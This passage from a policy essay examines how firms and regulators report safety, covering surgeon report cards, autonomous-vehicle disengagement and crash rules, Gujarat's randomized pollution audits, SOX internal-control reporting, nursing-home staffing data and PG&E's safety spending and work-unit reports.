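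The reports also did some good, since the sickest patients became more likely to be treated at teaching hospitals. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the harm was greater, at least in the short run. Their data cover at most the first four years, and poor surgeons might have improved or left the field over a longer period.

The researchers suggest reporting on everyone who has an illness, whether or not they have an operation, so that turning a patient away no longer improves the figure. California and Wisconsin had reports of this kind, and the researchers found no robust evidence of a shift towards healthier patients there. This only weakly supports the suggestion, because those reports relied on less detailed records and may have had little influence.

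### Driverless cars in California and nationwide

For years, California made companies that tested driverless cars report every "disengagement", or each time the car left autonomous mode. The count included occasions when a test driver took over as a precaution, so it made cautious companies look worse. A company that tells its drivers to take the wheel at the first doubt might record 50 disengagements in 10,000 miles. Another that tells them to wait until a crash seems close might record only five over the same distance, even though its tests are more dangerous.

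California has now dropped the measure under new rules it adopted on 28 April 2026, which the California DMV announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that companies had been over-reporting routine events unrelated to safety. A test driver's takeover now counts only if it follows a malfunction that stops the system from driving reliably. Companies must also report stranded vehicles, hard braking, collisions and miles travelled, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*.

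The new definition should remove most of the trivial entries, but it gives the company more to decide. Anyone can see that a driver took the wheel, but the company's engineers will usually be the ones who judge whether a malfunction made this necessary. Collisions and hard braking leave more evidence, and counts of them may be more useful.

Since 2021, the *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* from the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required certain manufacturers and operators to report crashes that involve driverless systems or advanced driver assistance. The order applies if the system was active at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, according to PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes*. A company therefore can't leave out a crash on the grounds that its software handed control back to the driver just before impact.

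Crashes are rarer than disengagements, so it takes longer to learn from them, but they are much harder to redefine because it is clear whether an air bag inflated, and hospitals and police keep their own records. Even so, the government can change which crashes count. According to NHTSA, an amended order took effect on 16 June 2025. Firms no longer have to report a crash involving a car with driver assistance just because the car was towed. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* explains that such a crash now counts only if someone died or went to hospital, the car hit a pedestrian or another vulnerable road user, or an air bag inflated. A fall in reported crashes after that date may reflect the new rule rather than safer cars. In 2026, NHTSA sought approval to continue the reports for three more years, with further changes.

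### A rule that names no figure

All of these rules specify what a firm has to count. In 2020, the SEC adopted a looser rule that required listed companies to discuss their "human capital" in their annual reports but did not prescribe an injury rate or any other safety figure. Human capital covers skills, training, demographics and safety, among other things, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Worker Safety Disclosure Rule Yielding Scattershot Results* (2022).

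Bloomberg Law's *Most Big Companies Share Scant Worker Safety Data in SEC Filings* (2023) reviewed the annual reports of the 70 industrial companies in the S&P 500. Only about 20 percent volunteered any safety data or referred readers to a separate sustainability report. Those figures may not be comparable, since one company can publish its injury rate and another its training hours. A reader also can't tell whether the other 80 percent had bad records or just didn't feel obliged to report anything. By contrast, Section 1503 lists exactly what mine owners must disclose, including every serious citation.

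### Repairs

Definitions have to be fixed as well as precise if readers want to compare one year with the next. A government that changes a definition can publish the figures under both versions for a year or two. Factories that fall below a reporting threshold also disappear from the data, even if the list of chemicals stays the same. A regulator could require any factory that has reported a chemical to keep reporting it for several more years. The EPA already lets factories with small quantities file a short form certifying that they need not give details, but GAO warned in *Toxic Chemical Releases* (2007) that a rule to widen the form's use could leave many communities with less information.

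The best denominator is one that the firm cannot easily choose. A company that has to report crashes per mile can still lower its rate by driving on empty roads in good weather, much as surgeons can improve their results by choosing healthy patients. The remedy is similar in both cases, which is to compare results under similar conditions. A company would find it harder to lower its rate of crashes per mile on city streets at night by driving somewhere else.

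Severity classes let readers pick out a serious incident among many minor ones. They also let readers make the comparison that worked in France, between events that managers can leave out and events that they can't. An event's class should depend on something physical, such as a shutdown or a hospital stay, because managers who judge severity themselves can put an event in a lower class instead of leaving it out.

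The evidence is strongest for independent records, because most of what researchers know about false or mistaken reports came from comparing them with other sources. Air monitor readings cast doubt on reported emissions, Oregon's files exposed Boeing's mistake, and Medicare records showed which patients the surgeons had stopped treating. All 29 environmental experts whom ProPublica asked about air pollution data wanted more factories to measure their emissions directly. Where monitors are too expensive or can't detect small amounts, a regulator can at least ask for the calculations, as Oregon does.

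Penalties also affect reporting, but their effect depends on what they punish. Bizet and colleagues cite a Norwegian field experiment by Kjetil Telle in which fines increased self-reporting and more frequent audits did not. In their model, managers declare fewer incidents when honest reporting has worse consequences, such as a fine for each declared incident. A penalty for hiding incidents leads managers to declare more, but the regulator first has to prove that someone hid one. When the EPA punishes a factory over its toxic release reports, it is almost always for failing to report, because a wrong estimate is so hard to prove.

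A late report is easier to prove. If a rule gives a firm 15 days after discovering an incident to report it, the regulator needs only the dates of discovery and reporting. The firm may lie about when it discovered the incident, but emails, repair orders and sensor logs usually have dates the regulator can check.

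## Practices checked by an auditor

Air monitors and hospital files happened to provide an independent check on firms' own figures, whereas an audit sends an outsider to the factory for that purpose. Auditors can examine precautions as well as results, so they may find a neglected filter before anything leaks. But in most audits, the factory chooses and pays the auditor.

### What goes into an audit report

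Some of the most detailed audit rules cover internal controls, which are the procedures American listed companies use to keep their accounts reliable. For instance, a company might forbid the clerk who orders filters from approving the payment for them. These companies' auditors follow *AS 2201*, a standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which supervises them.

An audit needs criteria, and under this standard the auditor must use the same recognised framework that managers used to assess their own controls. The audit opinion covers only what those criteria cover, so a company can pass an audit of its accounting controls and still run a dangerous factory.

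Auditors set the scope according to risk, starting with the accounts as a whole and working down to the places where an error would matter. They can skip controls whose failure could not reasonably lead to a serious misstatement, and must pay more attention where the risk is high. Nursing-home owners used deals with related companies to move profits, and the standard lists controls over such deals among those that may help against fraud.

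Auditors test a selection of controls and aim for reasonable assurance, which is less than certainty. They can rely partly on the company's internal auditors after judging how competent and objective those people are, but must do more of the work themselves where the risk is greater.

The auditor's report gives an opinion on whether the controls were effective on a particular date. A control that failed all spring but worked on that date need not affect the opinion. A single material weakness rules out a favourable opinion. When these audits began, a material weakness was defined as a flaw that left more than a remote likelihood that a material misstatement would not be prevented or detected (Ge and McVay, 2005).

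### A written procedure and a working one

Suppose the factory has a written rule that staff must inspect the filter every day. An auditor can confirm that the rule exists by reading it. Testing the rule's design means checking whether a daily inspection would catch a failing filter, and testing its operation means checking whether staff carry out the inspections. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2201 ARM Amendment*, the auditor's report must state that the audit tested both design and operation.

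Testing whether staff follow a practice over time takes much more work, because compliance on a single day is weak evidence. If staff skip one inspection in ten, an auditor who picks five days at random from a long log has a 59 percent chance of finding no gap. With 25 days, the chance falls to 7 percent. Staff can also fill in a log without doing the inspections, so the auditor may also have to measure the chimney's emissions.

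A reader who learns only that a factory "has an audited maintenance programme" can't tell which of these tests the auditor carried out. The report is more useful if it lists the tests, how many items the auditor sampled and how many failed.

### Factory audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on who should choose and pay the auditor comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Auditors visit each plant in three seasons, measure pollutants in its air and water, and send a report to the plant and the state regulator.

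The rules included sensible safeguards. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years. They could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and a firm could keep the same client for only three years in a row. The regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports. Yet auditors and plants told researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about 200 dollars), less than the cost of taking the measurements.

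Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. Their sample was all 473 plants that had to have private audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. They randomly placed 233 plants under new rules for two years and left 240 under the old ones:

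| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central pool, 45,000 rupees on average |
| Who checked the readings | Almost nobody | Engineering colleges, which repeated a random 20 percent without warning |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on accuracy |

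Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of plants that were under the old rules, without telling the auditors in advance. The auditors had reported that 93 percent of these plants met the limit for particles in smoke, but according to the colleges' readings, 59 percent exceeded it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with 19 percent of the colleges' readings. Auditors also invented figures just under the limit for some very clean plants, probably because this was cheaper than measuring.

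Across all the pollutants, auditors under the old rules were 29 percentage points more likely than the colleges to report that a reading met the limit. Under the new rules, the gap was about 5 points. Better auditors joining the scheme can't explain the drop, because some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more pollution under the new ones. For one measure of water pollution, their reported readings were about 27 milligrams per litre higher under the new rules, against a legal limit of 30.

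Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues measured emissions at plants in both groups and found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules. A standard deviation measures how widely the readings varied. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from J-PAL, the research network the researchers belong to, describes this as a 28 percent cut in air and water pollution. But most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

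The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed because the plants that cleaned up were the dirtiest ones. This fits how the regulator behaved. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10 percent of cases where a plant was less than 50 percent over the limit, but in more than 70 percent where a plant exceeded it tenfold. Honest audits therefore mattered most to plants that risked serious penalties, and they might have changed nothing under a regulator that never acted.

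A few plants under the old rules had extremely high readings, which increase the estimated fall in pollution. Capping them reduces the estimate from 0.21 to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think the readings were real. About 30 percent of the plants filed no audit each year, and the researchers found signs that the dirtiest plants under the old rules were among those that didn't file.

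The experiment also can't show how much each part of the new arrangement contributed, because every plant under the new rules got all of them. Reported pollution jumped at these plants just when the accuracy bonus began, which is some evidence that the bonus had an effect, but this comparison was not randomised. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Without repeat readings, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still invent the numbers. Repeat readings would be a weak deterrent without random assignment, because plants would still prefer to hire lenient auditors.

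### Internal controls at companies that restated their accounts

In the United States, section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after a series of accounting scandals, requires managers to report each year on whether their company's controls over financial reporting are effective. At larger companies, the auditor must also give an opinion on the controls. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) supervises the auditors, but the companies they audit hire and pay them.

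In *How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, Rice and Weber (2011) measured how often these reports miss a weakness. They studied companies that later corrected their published accounts and that, by later evidence, had weak controls when the errors occurred. Only 32.4 percent of the reports filed with the original, faulty accounts disclosed a material weakness, and the rest described the controls as effective. The share that disclosed also fell over time, so a decline in reported weaknesses doesn't show that controls improved.

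This detection rate makes a favourable report rather uninformative. Suppose that 10 of every 100 companies have a material weakness, auditors report a third of these, and they never raise a false alarm. About 97 companies then get a favourable report, and nearly 7 of them have a weakness. A favourable report therefore lowers a reader's estimate of the risk only from 10 percent to about 7 percent. A report in which a company admits a weakness is far more informative, because companies have little reason to admit a weakness they do not have.

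The real detection rate may be higher than a third. A company that discloses a weakness early may fix it before its accounts go wrong, and it would then not appear in a sample of companies that had to correct their accounts. Rice and Weber warn that their results may not apply to other companies.

The incentives of managers and auditors help explain the missing reports. Companies were less likely to disclose an existing weakness if they needed outside capital, which gave them more reason to reassure investors, or if they paid their auditor more for non-audit services, which gave the auditor more business to lose. Large companies and clients of the largest audit firms also disclosed less often. Disclosure was more common where auditors put in more effort or the auditor or management had recently changed. New managers can blame a weakness on their predecessors, and a new auditor has no earlier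 favourable opinion to defend. These are correlations, and some may reflect how hard a weakness was to find rather than a wish to hide it.

A later study by Rice, Weber and Biyu Wu looked at what happened to companies that failed to disclose weak controls. According to the American Accounting Association, it covered 659 companies that corrected their accounts between November 2004 and 2010. Of these, 134 had reported a material weakness in their controls beforehand and 525 had not. When they corrected their accounts, 314 of the 525 acknowledged that their controls had been weak. So about 30 percent of the 448 companies that reported a weakness at either point had done so before the correction.

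The study found little sign that lawsuits or regulators punished companies for not reporting weaknesses. If anything, companies that had reported a weakness fared worse after correcting their accounts, perhaps because their managers could no longer plausibly claim ignorance. A manager who suspects a weakness may therefore be safer not looking for it. Managers of French nuclear plants faced a similar problem.

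### Nursing-home stars and nursing-home payrolls

American nursing homes show how much verification can change a figure, because the same homes have reported both checked and unchecked figures. The federal Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) give each home one to five stars, based on an inspection, staffing and measures of the quality of care (Brookings 2016). Inspectors visit the home, and their findings set the starting number of stars. Good figures for staffing and quality of care can add to that number, and homes reported these figures themselves when researchers studied the system.

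The inspection score is harder to inflate, in part because CMS ranks homes within each state and, according to Chief Healthcare Executive, gives five stars for inspections to only the top 10 percent. A home that wants a better overall rating therefore has a reason to improve the figures it reports itself, and the reward is large. After the ratings came out, five-star homes gained more than 6 percent in market share and one-star homes lost 8 percent, according to research cited by Brookings.

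Han, Yaraghi and Gopal (2018), in *Winning at All Costs*, looked for inflated self-reported figures at 1,219 Californian nursing homes from 2009 to 2013, using star ratings, financial accounts and complaints to the state. According to HealthExec's *How nursing homes may be gaming Medicare star ratings*, the inspection scores had little correlation with the self-reported ones, either at the time or later. That alone doesn't prove dishonesty, because the two scores can measure different things, such as kitchen cleanliness and the number of bedsores.

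Nobody audited the homes' figures, so the researchers had to infer how many homes had inflated their ratings. They picked a group that showed no sign of inflation and modeled the ratings such homes could reach. According to the NIHCM Foundation (2017), which funded the work, they then flagged any other home whose rating was above the highest that the model predicted. They flagged 6 to 8.5 percent of homes, and larger and for-profit homes were more likely to be among them. The method would miss a home that inflated its figures but stayed below the predicted maximum, and it could flag a home that was better than the model predicted.

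CMS later changed how it collected the staffing figures. Homes used to report their own staffing for a short period around the yearly inspection. They now submit daily, payroll-linked records for the whole year through a system called the Payroll-Based Journal. Geng, Stevenson and the Harvard health policy researcher David Grabowski analysed a year of these records in *Daily Nursing Home Staffing Levels Highly Variable, Often Below CMS Expectations* (2019).

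The payroll records showed lower staffing than the homes' own reports had. Grabowski gave two likely reasons in Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *New data reveals highly variable staffing at nursing homes* (2019). Payroll records leave less room for generous estimates, and homes had more staff than usual around the time of the inspection. The second reason can apply even when a home reports accurately. If a home has ten nurses on duty for the two weeks around its inspection and seven for the rest of the year, it can truthfully report ten, though its yearly average is 7.1.

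Daily records also showed that staffing varied widely from day to day and was low at weekends, which averages would hide. CMS calculates an expected staffing level for each home from how much care its residents need. Vanderbilt Health reports that, among more than 15,000 homes, 54 percent met this level on less than 20 percent of days. For registered nurse staffing, 91 percent of homes met the expected level less than 60 percent of the time. The expected level is a benchmark for the ratings, so falling below it was not in itself a violation.

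Staffing is still an input, and payroll records show only that someone was paid to be there. A home could also reclassify a nurse who does paperwork as one who cares for residents. But reported staff hours are harder to inflate than reported spending, because overpaying a related company raises spending without adding nurses to the payroll.

### What makes an audit hard to game, and the price

Figures became more accurate in both Gujarat and the nursing homes, but for different reasons. In Gujarat, the plant lost its influence over the auditor who took the readings, while CMS switched to payroll records that the homes already kept. Using existing records is probably cheaper where they are available. False entries are also harder to sustain when employees expect their wages to match them, though someone still has to compare the entries with the wages. Few safety practices leave a record as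 convenient as a payroll.

Independent audits cost more. The new rules in Gujarat nearly doubled the average audit fee, because the old fee didn't cover the cost of an honest audit. Duflo and colleagues estimate the total extra cost at about 1,300 dollars per plant, including repeat readings and new pollution equipment, and the benefit of cleaner air and water at about 7,300 dollars per plant. They call these estimates tentative because the damage from pollution and the cost of reducing it are both uncertain.

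Random repeat checks are a relatively cheap part of checking auditors' work. If each of an audit team's 15 plants has a one in five chance of a repeat visit, there is only a 3.5 percent chance that none will be revisited. This applies Holmstrom's idea of collecting a costly signal at random. Repeat checks work for pollution because two competent people who measure the same pipe within a few days should get similar numbers. Two accountants can honestly disagree about whether a flaw in a company's controls is a material weakness, so a second opinion would be a weaker test of the first. Narrower criteria would make checking easier but leave more of the company's practices outside the audit.

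Regulators also need enough qualified auditors. The Gujarat study had 42 audit firms in its first year. Random assignment would help much less in an industry with three, especially if each also sold advice to the companies it audited. An auditor may need months to understand a complex company, and each newly assigned auditor would have to start over. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors to such companies for longer than a year. Their experiment lasted only two years, and they caution that the colleges and the auditors might have begun to collude if it had continued.

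Gujarat extended random assignment and fixed fees to the whole state in 2015, using software to pick auditors so that neither officials nor auditors can influence the choice. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that also require random assignment. The rules bar auditors from checking their own earlier work or holding a financial interest in the project. But they leave fees to later guidelines, and the tasks they list for auditors include audits assigned by the project's owner, which is hard to reconcile with random assignment. The National Productivity Council's *About Environment Audit Designated Agency* states that the government chose the council on 18 March 2026 to run the scheme, and that application forms for auditors will be available soon.

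## Spending and results reported side by side by California utilities

California requires its large energy utilities to report both their safety spending and their safety results. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates them, included both requirements in one 2019 decision, D.19-04-020, so readers can compare spending and results for the same company and year. The most detailed records are for Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), which supplies gas and electricity in northern and central California. Its history also shows why neither kind of figure is enough on its own.

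### Gas-safety money before the San Bruno explosion

On 9 September 2010, a PG&E gas pipeline ruptured in San Bruno, near San Francisco. The explosion killed eight people and destroyed 38 homes. The pipe was 30 inches wide, according to *Pacific Gas & Electric Pipeline Rupture in San Bruno, CA*, an account by PHMSA, the federal pipeline regulator. The pipe was part of the company's transmission network, nearly 5,700 miles of large pipelines that feed nearly 92,000 miles of smaller distribution lines.

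PG&E's customers had already paid for work on these pipes. Every few years, a California utility forecasts its costs in a general rate case, and the CPUC decides how much the utility may collect from customers. The utility can move money between programmes if it has good reason to, because its forecasts are about two years old by the time it starts spending. If it spends less than the CPUC authorized, its shareholders can profit in the short term.

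After the explosion, CPUC staff had Overland Consulting, a firm of utility auditors, compare PG&E's actual spending on gas transmission and storage with the authorized amounts. The audit's manager defended the results in sworn testimony. Harpster (2012), in *Rebuttal Testimony of Gary Harpster*, also set out how far PG&E's own expert disagreed:

| | Overland | PG&E's expert |
|---|---|---|
| Operations and maintenance, 1997–2010 | $40 million under | $19 million over |
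| Capital spending, 1997–2010 | $117 million under | $262 million over |
| Average return on equity, 1999–2010 | 14.3% | 14.6% |
| Revenue beyond what the authorized return required, 1999–2010 | $435 million | $479.5 million |

Both sides agreed that the business had been very profitable. Much of their disagreement about spending was over how much the CPUC had authorized. For some years, Overland had to reconstruct the capital budget from the papers behind a rate settlement.

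They also disagreed about whether to count the $22 million that PG&E had spent responding to the explosion. PG&E's expert included it, but Harpster excluded it because the spending resulted from violations of safety rules. Without it, the expert's $19 million overspend would become a $3 million underspend. A safety spending figure can therefore rise because of an accident if it includes the cost of responding to it.

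Brattle's *Analysis of Actual Pipeline Expenditures*, written by consultants who testified in the case, maintains that PG&E spent at least the authorized amounts and criticizes the audit. Even by Overland's figures, the shortfall was about 4 percent of the authorized operating budget and 7 percent of the capital budget. It varied widely from year to year. Against a $75 million capital budget, PG&E spent $32 million in 1999 and $133 million in 2002. These totals cannot show whether the unspent money would have gone to the pipe that exploded.

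Overland later audited the distribution lines as well. Van Derbeken reported in the San Francisco Chronicle story *PG&E shorted gas-system safety, audit finds* that from 1999 to 2010 PG&E left unspent more than $50 million it was authorized to spend on these lines. The auditors blamed executives for focusing too much on containing costs, but could not establish exactly where the money went. PG&E disputed some of the findings and told reporters that it had recently spent more on system improvements than it received from customers, as Claims Journal (2013) also reported.

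### Bonuses for finding fewer leaks

PG&E's leak count, like its budgets, was misleading. Until 2007, managers earned bonuses if their crews reported fewer leaks in the distribution lines, according to Van Derbeken. After the bonuses ended, the company had to reinspect the whole distribution system, and the average number of high-priority leaks that crews reported each year rose nearly tenfold.

A manager can earn such a bonus by repairing pipes, but also by searching less carefully for leaks or grading them as less serious. News & Review's *Leaky safety system* reports that an internal audit in April 2008 found that the bonus policy was producing inaccurate surveys. CBS News' *PG&E Memo Says Downgrading Leaks Could Cut Costs* describes a March 2008 memo suggesting that lower grades could save nearly $5 million. A PG&E spokesman replied that the company wanted managers to observe trends,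 not to downgrade leaks automatically, and that it later suspended the memo. In a fax that April, Newkirk (2008) complained that an internal report encouraged supervisors to lower the grades of leaks instead of repairing them. The CPUC's files contain this allegation as one person's complaint, not a finding.

Some employees said they had objected to the incentives even earlier, at the 2007 shareholders' meeting, according to an internal email (Cherry, 2011, *San Francisco Chronicle story re 2008 Leak Survey Audit*).

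PG&E (2011) acknowledged that its April 2008 audit had found several deficiencies. The company made all its leak surveyors requalify, dismissed some employees and resurveyed almost 5 million gas services, the pipes that connect customers to the mains. CPUC (2010) records that the commission's safety staff worried about leaks that earlier surveys had missed and pressed PG&E to work faster. PG&E brought its deadline forward from the end of 2010 to 22 October.

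The new figures were also hard to interpret. PG&E (2011) told the federal regulator that its reported leak repairs had risen from 7,844 in 2007 to 58,089 in 2009 because crews had surveyed more pipes and the company had changed how it counted non-hazardous leaks above ground. The rise therefore does not measure how many leaks PG&E had previously missed. The counting change applied only to non-hazardous leaks, so it cannot explain the rise in high-priority ones, but the wider survey may explain part of it. Leaks per thousand services surveyed, under one fixed definition, would have been a better measure.

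The low leak count may also have made the low spending look reasonable, because a company that records few leaks can argue that it needs little money for repairs.

### What a spending report contains

PG&E began filing spending reports in 2011, according to a history published by the CPUC. *Safety-Related Spending Accountability Report for Pacific Gas and Electric* (2016), the commission staff's first full comparison of authorized and actual spending, shows that PG&E spent 8 percent less than authorized on safety-related work in 2014 and 7 percent more in 2015. Over the two years, it spent 1 percent less than authorized, or 3 percent less excluding costs it could later recover from customers. PG&E gave two reasons for the differences. The CPUC did not settle the 2014 budget until August, when the company was already working to its own budget. Authorized capital spending then fell in 2015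 and 2016, and PG&E spread its work across the years to avoid speeding up and then slowing down.

Some activities were much further from the plan. In both years, PG&E spent less than half of its authorized budget for mapping gas distribution lines, although the CPUC had made this mapping a safety priority. Overland's audit had earlier cited a consultant who found critical deficiencies in the company's training, supervision and record keeping for gas-line mapping.

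Under the current rules, a utility lists each programme related to safety, reliability or maintenance with its authorized and actual cost. Where it can, it adds the planned and completed work units, meaning physical units of finished work, such as one pole inspected or one mile of line replaced. It must explain any of these differences:

- Operating expenses differ from the authorized amount by more than $10 million, or by more than both $5 million and 20 percent.
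- Capital spending differs by more than $20 million, or by more than both $10 million and 20 percent.
- Completed work units differ from the plan by more than 20 percent.

CPUC's *2024 Pacific Gas and Electric Company Risk Spending Accountability Report Review* (2025), which has the latest figures, reports that PG&E spent $15.8 billion, 15.4 percent more than the authorized $13.7 billion. This total is of little use as a measure of safety because it includes computer systems, staff benefits and connections for new customers. It also combines overspending in some areas with underspending in others. Capital spending on electric distribution was 35 percent over budget, while operating spending was 28 percent under budget for gas distribution and 27 percent under for gas transmission and storage. PG&E spent $26.9 million on surveying distribution lines for leaks, 30 percent less than authorized.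 It may have surveyed fewer lines or surveyed them more cheaply, but the dollar figures alone don't show which.

### Spending more and doing less

Work units are most useful where spending and activity move in different directions. One of PG&E's programmes replaces worn overhead equipment, such as crossarms and leaking transformers, before it causes an outage. Its 2024 figures were:

| | Authorized | Actual | Difference |
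|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | $144.9 million | $252.2 million | +74% |
| Cost per unit | $7,415 | $14,149 | +91% |
| Units, calculated from the two rows above | about 19,500 | about 17,800 | −9% |

PG&E attributed the higher unit cost to labour and said that the scope of the work had not changed. The authorized unit cost was also out of date because it relied on data from 2016 to 2018. PG&E had requested a unit cost of $12,677 based on newer data. The overspend is therefore weak evidence of waste and no evidence of extra safety work. If the calculated units are right, PG&E did 9 percent less work than planned, a shortfall too small to require a separate explanation.

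The Public Advocates Office, a body within the CPUC that represents customers, responded to PG&E's spending report for 2023 in *Comments of the Public Advocates Office* (Gordon and Wuerth, 2024). It examined the company's intrusive inspections, which check wooden poles for decay. In 2023, PG&E spent more than its authorized budget on these inspections but left 55 percent of them undone. The completed inspections must therefore have cost, on average, at least 2.2 times as much as planned. A reader who saw only the spending would have thought that PG&E was inspecting more poles than it had promised. Pole failures had started 28 reportable fires in the previous four years, one of which burned over 300 acres.

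A utility can also overspend because it does more work than planned. In 2024, PG&E's repairs to overhead equipment cost more than six times the authorized amount. Each repair cost 2.6 times the planned amount, which implies that PG&E completed about 2.4 times as many repairs as planned. It was trying to reduce its repair backlog in areas with a high fire threat, as it had promised in its wildfire plan.

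Work units have their own weaknesses, including that a company can reclassify what counts as one. PG&E planned five jobs for 2024 in a programme to remove corrosion from exposed gas pipes and recoat them, and completed 23. But 12 of the 23 counted only because the company had lowered the length of recoated pipe that qualified as a capital project from 100 feet to 40. Under the old definition it would have reported 11, still more than it had planned.

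Utilities can also move spending between categories. In 2024, PG&E appeared to underspend its emergency-preparedness budget by 79 percent, or $155 million. Much of the planned work had moved to a new wildfire-prevention category, which had no authorized budget and $97 million of spending. PG&E said it wanted to identify wildfire work more clearly. CPUC staff had to ask for a table matching the old categories to the new ones, and told the company to include it in later reports.

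### Worn power lines left in place

The Public Advocates Office has complained most persistently about overhead conductors, the wires that carry electricity between poles. One PG&E programme replaces deteriorated conductors outside the areas with the highest fire threat. The company left 68 percent of the authorized work undone from 2020 to 2022 and 64 percent in 2023, when it did not replace 47 miles of line. In 2024 it spent $4.9 million of the $46.9 million authorized.

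The safety performance metrics that PG&E files under the same 2019 decision show about 3,000 "wires down" a year, meaning wires that fail and touch the ground or another object. Because these failures are frequent, their count is less subject to luck than a count of explosions, but it doesn't show whether the company did the work it had planned to prevent them. The spending report does show this, but not how many of the 3,000 failures the skipped work would have prevented.

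In comments that the CPUC summarized in 2025, the Office argued that skipping the work was also bad value. It calculated that PG&E had underspent the conductor programme by $101 million from 2020 to 2024, and had overspent its emergency-replacement budget by about $220 million in 2024 alone. In the Office's view, the company saved on planned replacements and then paid more to replace wires that had failed. The link is plausible, but the emergency budget also pays for other broken equipment, so it is unclear from these figures how much of the overspend came from old conductors. There was stronger evidence of neglect from an independent safety monitor, which reported that PG&E was replacing only about half the miles a year that its own standards required.

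The Office's earlier comments also cite 101 fires that overhead conductors started in high-risk areas from 2017 to 2022. These fires show that conductors can be dangerous, but they provide little evidence about this programme, which mainly concerns lines outside those areas.

PG&E says it moved the money to more urgent work. When it completed its forecast in early 2021, it did not expect so many emergency repairs and requests for new connections, which it has a duty to serve. It also gave priority to preventing fires in the most dangerous areas and relied on inspections to manage the risk elsewhere. This could be the right decision, because forcing the company to follow a three-year-old plan might leave more dangerous equipment in place. But PG&E did not tell CPUC staff how much money went to each of the other programmes, so they could not check whether the choice was prudent.

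### What happens after a utility files its report

Gordon and Wuerth object that no oversight follows the filings beyond the staff's annual review. Nobody has to approve a plan for catching up on missed work, or decide whether the work is still necessary. The Office asked PG&E for plans and timetables for 40 programmes. The company first objected that the request was outside the report's scope, and later said the managers responsible had identified no specific action plans. It added that some programmes might still catch up before the rate period ended.

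The CPUC had considered requiring such plans in 2022 but decided against it because utilities would already have to track their cumulative spending and report each programme's completion status. These entries have been less helpful than it hoped. In 2023, PG&E marked one underground maintenance programme as "Proceeding as Planned" although it had left 20 percent of the work undone, saying it could not yet predict whether spending over the whole period would be above or below the budget. In its 2024 report, PG&E gave a completion status for only some of the programmes that had underspent, and the staff asked it to cover all of them in future.

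The reports have some consequences. When a utility asks again for money for work it has postponed, the CPUC looks at the request critically, and the earlier reports show what customers have already funded. Auditors can use spending records in a similar way. An audit by Energy Safety (2021), the state agency that oversees utilities' wildfire plans, compared PG&E's wildfire spending with its rate-case budgets and identified costs that customers perhaps should not have to pay. These checks give regulators some power over the company, but mainly over its next budget, and a worn conductor can stay in place for years before that budget is set.

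### The cost of preventing a fire

Even a company that completes all its planned work may have chosen an expensive way to reduce risk. PG&E can prevent some wildfires by burying its power lines, or by setting its protective equipment to cut power faster when the system detects a hazard. It tried these fast-trip settings on 170 circuits in late 2021 and extended them to about 1,000 in 2022.

In 2024, PG&E spent $109 million less than authorized on patrols and other emergency work related to the fast-trip settings. The company had expected outages to rise in proportion to the number of circuits, but they did not, and the weather was favourable. A reader who used spending to measure safety would have seen a decline, although the protection was still in place and had cost less to run.

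A comparison of costs and results, with invented numbers, shows how a cheaper measure can prevent more fires. Suppose that 1,000 miles of power line start ten fires a year, spread evenly. Burying a mile costs $3 million and prevents every fire on it. Fast-trip settings cost $10 million a year for the whole 1,000 miles and prevent half of the fires. Over 30 years, ignoring inflation and interest, $300 million would buy:

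| | Burying 100 miles | Fast-trip settings on 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| Fires prevented | 30 | 150 |
| Cost to the utility per fire prevented | $10 million | $2 million |

A spending report would show the same $300 million for burying the lines and for the faster settings, although the settings prevent five times as many fires. The report would also omit what outages cost customers. If outages from the faster settings cost customers $50 million a year, the full cost would be $12 million per fire prevented, and burying the lines would be the better choice. To compare the two, a reader needs the number of fires and the length of the outages as well as the utility's costs.

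Utilities also have a financial reason to prefer construction. CPUC staff explained in 2016 that a utility earns a return on capital investments, such as buried lines, but not on operating expenses, such as patrols. Publishing total safety spending could strengthen this preference if readers treated higher spending as a sign of greater care.

### Missed work and rare accidents

For some hazards, the work units revealed a problem that a count of accidents might have missed for years because the accidents are rare. PG&E inspected none of the underground manholes it was supposed to inspect in 2023, and it had decided not to inspect any in 2022. A manhole explosion in San Francisco in 2023 damaged property and cut off power to 391 customers. The Public Advocates Office cites the explosion as an example of the risk but does not establish that an inspection would have prevented it.

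The same is true of old gas pipes in places where the ground may move. PG&E aimed to replace or otherwise deal with 123 miles of high-risk pipe, and had finished almost 99 miles by the end of 2023. It completed more than 20 miles in 2018 but only 0.15 miles in 2022 and 0.06 in 2023. At the 2023 rate, the remaining 24 miles would take about 400 years. Until a landslide breaks one of these pipes, readers can't tell from the record of ruptures that the work has almost stopped.

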